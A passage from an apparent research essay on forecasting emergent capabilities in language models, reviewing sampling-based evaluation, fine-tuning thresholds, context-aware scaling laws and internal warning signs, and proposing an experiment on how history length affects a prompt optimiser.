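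Results were more favourable on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps. With 128 attempts, GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort solved 82.5% of the hard tasks with the original harness and 88.9% to 92.1% with optimised ones. At high effort, it solved 92.1% with the original. Optimising the harness therefore somewhat expanded the set of hard tasks the model could solve, but no more than raising the reasoning effort did.

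A harness can also make a model worse at new tasks. When Kim and colleagues moved the classification harness to three other datasets, pass@64 fell by 6 to 11 points. The harness selected its prompt based partly on the number of labels. For 30 or more short labels, it used a prompt that allowed several answers. That suits criminal cases with more than one charge, but one of the new datasets, the bank messages with 77 intents, allows only one answer per message.

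The study covers a handful of tasks and models, and it doesn't vary how much history the optimiser receives. It also measures what the model inside the harness can do, not whether the optimiser gains an ability. A long history could lead an optimiser to write a harness it would never have written from a short one, even if that harness only elicits what the model inside it could already do. An experimenter could use the same method to test for this by giving one optimiser a short and a long history, collecting many proposals from each, and checking whether the long history produces working ideas that never appear with the short one.

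## Predicting a jump before it is seen

The experimenter has to collect more proposals from each history when the new idea is rarer. If one proposal in 1,000 contains the idea, the chance of missing it in n proposals is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 proposals and 37% for 1,000. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 proposals.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one |
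|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Suppose a success rate rises tenfold at every step, from 0.01% to 10% over four steps. A test with 100 trials per step would probably show no successes at the first two steps, about one at the third and about ten at the fourth, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Measuring a rate takes far more trials than seeing one success. To measure a rate with a typical error of a tenth of its value, an experimenter needs about 100 successes, which takes about 100,000 trials when the rate is 0.1%.

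### Sampling until an answer is right

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such small rates by sampling answers to each question until r of them are right, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. If the model keeps failing, sampling stops after about 100,000 answers.

With r = 1, this estimate is too high on average, because lucky early successes pull the average up so much. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average of 1/K is about 0.7%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes the bias.

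They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's success rate from the smaller models' rates. They assumed that −ln(success rate) follows a power law in model size, the same form that roughly predicted GPT-3's addition score.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
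| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract gives only the best of these four results. The forecasts also cover only a small increase in scale, since the largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the second largest. Still, a test with one answer per question would have missed most of the progress on the last two tasks.

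The method did worse on eight tasks that test whether a model can follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five of them, progress sped up with model size in a way the power law doesn't allow. Hu and colleagues could fit a more flexible curve to these results afterwards, but they did not predict them. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. An optimiser also has to find patterns in its prompt, so these failures matter more here than the success with programs.

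An experimenter can apply the sampling method to one model by measuring its success rate at several context lengths, instead of comparing models of different sizes. The method needs a task on which guessing almost never works, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning models that still fail

Multiple-choice tests need another approach. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, train weak models on the task itself. Fine-tuned models begin to beat guessing at a higher pre-training loss than untuned ones, so the ability shows up in weaker models. The more examples they train on, the further the threshold moves. If E is the loss at the threshold and D is the number of training examples, the relation is roughly:

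E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for untuned models.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. When they left out later snapshots, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests.

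The forecasts can be fragile. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, leaving out the last snapshot raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. In a trial on harder programming problems, the forecast was that Llama 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, but this can't be checked because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this method can't directly forecast what a fixed model will do with a longer context. In a more relevant side experiment on MMLU, going from no examples to five did not move the threshold. Prefix tuning, which puts a trained list of numbers before the prompt and leaves the weights alone, did not move it either. But even a very restricted update to the weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

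This counts against the third premise, that adding context is scaling in the relevant sense, because extra material in the prompt did not make up for a weaker model. But five examples are very few, and Snell and colleagues say that hundreds or thousands might have more effect.

### Formulas that include context length

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put training compute C and prompt length n into one formula:

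score = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

The penalty lowers the score once the prompt exceeds the context window. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because the bracketed terms are multiplied together, a long prompt raises the score little when the model has had too little training.

For a single model and a prompt that fits, the first bracket and the penalty are constant. The formula then reduces to:

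score = S × [1 − exp(−(n/m)^β)]

S is the highest score the model can reach, and m is a characteristic length. If β is 1 or less, the score rises fastest at the start. If β is well above 1, it stays near zero and then climbs steeply. With S = 100%, m = 10,000 tokens and β = 3, the formula gives:

| Prompt length | Score | Trials for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.0125% | About 24,000 |
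| 1,000 tokens | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 5,000 tokens | 12% | 24 |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% | 3 |
| 20,000 tokens | Over 99.9% | 1 |

An experimenter who ran 100 trials at each of the first two lengths would probably see only failures. With enough trials, they would find that doubling the length multiplies the success rate by eight, a clear sign of a steep rise. They still couldn't tell where the rise would end, because they couldn't determine S from the early results.

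Montgomery and colleagues tested the formula on 12 versions of Llama 2 with context windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using prompts with up to 511 solved examples. They fitted it to results from prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict the results for longer ones. The average error was 1.7 points in arithmetic, 6.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.6 in translation.

This is good evidence that the formula can forecast a levelling-off, but weak evidence that it can forecast a jump, because the gains from extra examples soon shrank on these tasks. The formula also can't describe a decline inside the window, which many newer tests have found. The models were also poor at using long prompts. The versions with the largest window scored only 13% and 16% on RULER, the set of needle-finding tests, when the prompt filled the window.

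The Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues also applies to a fixed model. They hoped it would help people test a prompt with a few examples and then decide whether one with many is worth running. But it fitted real models no better than simpler curves did, so the forecast still depends heavily on which formula is used.

### How often simple laws fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested whether pre-training loss predicted scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed a simple scaling law. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or rose sharply in an S-shaped curve.

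Whether a scaling law appears can depend on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean law in another, although both included models trained on the same public collection of web text. The studies differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. An experiment with only 20, 30 and 40 past instructions could also miss a trend because its range is too narrow.

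Lourie and colleagues tested one family of formulas and counted a smooth S-curve as a failure, so their 39% isn't a success rate for forecasting in general. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict accuracy directly from the training budget instead of from loss, and keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. For models of up to 17 billion parameters, a power law for the logarithm of accuracy fitted the results on several popular tests well. The two findings are compatible if simple laws hold for some tasks under one consistent training recipe.

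Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed formula because tasks scale in so many different ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested the earlier laws on hard reasoning tasks, such as olympiad programming. Finding out why some instructions work is arguably closer to those tasks than to the standard tests.

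### Warning signs inside the model

Researchers can also forecast a change in a model's score from an earlier change inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this on induction heads, which help a model copy repeated text and need an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their random starting weights. The earlier head passed a set strength about 975 training steps before the model could copy repeated text. A forecast based on this delay, with a margin of 150 steps either way, was right for 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

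A rule based on the training loss ranked the original runs just as accurately but gave only 50 steps' warning. A high correlation therefore doesn't make a useful forecast if the signal appears at almost the same time as the event.

Howe also built a language in which the earlier head was useful for another reason, and then prevented the models from learning to copy. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs, although the ability never did. These false alarms disappeared when the warning also required an early improvement in copying.

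The grid experiments with Llama suggest a similar signal for a fixed model, since its activations came to match the grid shortly before its predictions improved quickly. False alarms are possible here too, because Arditi found the grid pattern alongside poor predictions. To trust such a signal in an optimiser, an experimenter would need to check that it does not appear when the histories contain nothing to learn.

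### An experiment on an optimiser

The existing comparisons of histories can't show the shape of the curve, because OPRO's list stayed at 20 entries and Xu and colleagues compared only the best 20 trials with all of them. A better experiment would use histories of 20, 60, 200, 600 and 2,000 entries, which are about evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper, distinguishes three budgets: training, computation at decision time and the supply of context. To attribute a gain to one of them, Qiu recommends varying it and holding the other two fixed. Testing the effect of context here means using the same version of the optimiser throughout, with the same number of proposals and the same limit on reasoning. New proposals must not enter the history, because they would change its content during the test.

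1. The experimenter builds five separate archives of 2,000 instructions, removes near-copies and scores every instruction on the same 260 problems.
2. From each archive, they draw 20 entries at random, add more to make 60, and continue up to 2,000. Each history thus contains all the shorter ones.
3. For every length, the optimiser reads the four versions of the history in the table below and writes 40 new instructions from each.
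4. The scorer tries every new instruction on 260 fresh problems.

| Version | What the optimiser reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the entries with their real scores | The effect of the longer history |
| Shuffled | The same entries with the scores reassigned at random | Whether the optimiser uses the scores |
| Padded | The first 20 entries plus irrelevant text of equal length | The effect of length alone |
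| Best 20 | Only the 20 highest-scoring entries of that history | Whether a few good entries are enough |

At 20 entries, all versions except the shuffled one are identical, which leaves 18 different conditions and 3,600 new instructions. Scoring these instructions takes 936,000 problem attempts, and scoring the archives takes another 2.6 million. The total is about 8.5 times the number of attempts used for scoring in one full run of OPRO.

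At least five archives are needed to see whether a result repeats. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced ten copies of each of several small models through training. In the smaller sizes, some copies never learned a simple repetition task that others learned. A fixed optimiser has only one set of weights, so it does not vary between training runs, but its results can still depend on which entries it reads, the order of those entries and randomness in its sampling.

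The experimenter needs at least three scores. Two are continuous, namely average accuracy and the average log-probability that the scorer gives to the right answers. The third counts each new instruction as a pass or fail, and is the share that beat a fixed threshold, such as the accuracy of the archive's best instruction on fresh problems.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both continuous scores stay nearly flat and then rise steeply with the full history, in most archives and in none of the controls | A jump caused by the longer history |
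| Both continuous scores rise at first and then stop changing | A plateau |
| The share above the mark rises steeply, but both continuous scores rise steadily | A scoring effect |
| The full and shuffled versions rise together | A benefit from more wordings, not from their scores |
| The full and best-20 versions rise together | A benefit from better entries, not from more of them |
| The padded version falls while the full one stays level | A gain from the history that the cost of length cancels out |

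A steep rise between 200 and 600 entries would call for further tests at 300, 400 and 500. Each archive also needs its own curve, because an average across archives could hide sudden rises.

The effect may be small. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 4.7% and o3-mini's by about 1.8%. If each condition uses 200 new instructions, and wording moves accuracy by about 8 points either way, the measured difference between two conditions has a typical error of about 0.8 points. The experiment would probably detect a difference of 2.5 points but miss a difference of 1 point, so accuracy that looks flat could still be rising slowly.

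A flat result could also mean that the archives held nothing more to learn. A trial run that needs less compute can rule this out by replacing the scorer with a formula, such as one that adds eight points only if an instruction both asks for a check and mentions units. The experimenter then knows what the optimiser should find. If the optimiser misses it even with 2,000 entries, the problem is how it uses the history.

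To turn the experiment into a forecast, the experimenter would test the short histories first and publish a prediction before testing the long ones. Suppose an idea appears in 3 of 3,000 proposals when the history has 20 entries and in 15 of 3,000 when it has 60. One forecast assumes the log-odds grow with the square root of the number of entries, as in the worked example for the persona formula, and the other with the logarithm of that number.

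| Entries | Square-root forecast | Logarithmic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 11% | 3% |
| 600 | 95% | 13% |

Both forecasts match the first two results exactly, but only one predicts a near-complete switch by 600 entries. A few hundred proposals with 200 entries could help choose between them, though the choice would remain uncertain because three successes in 3,000 are consistent with a true rate from 0.02% to 0.3%.
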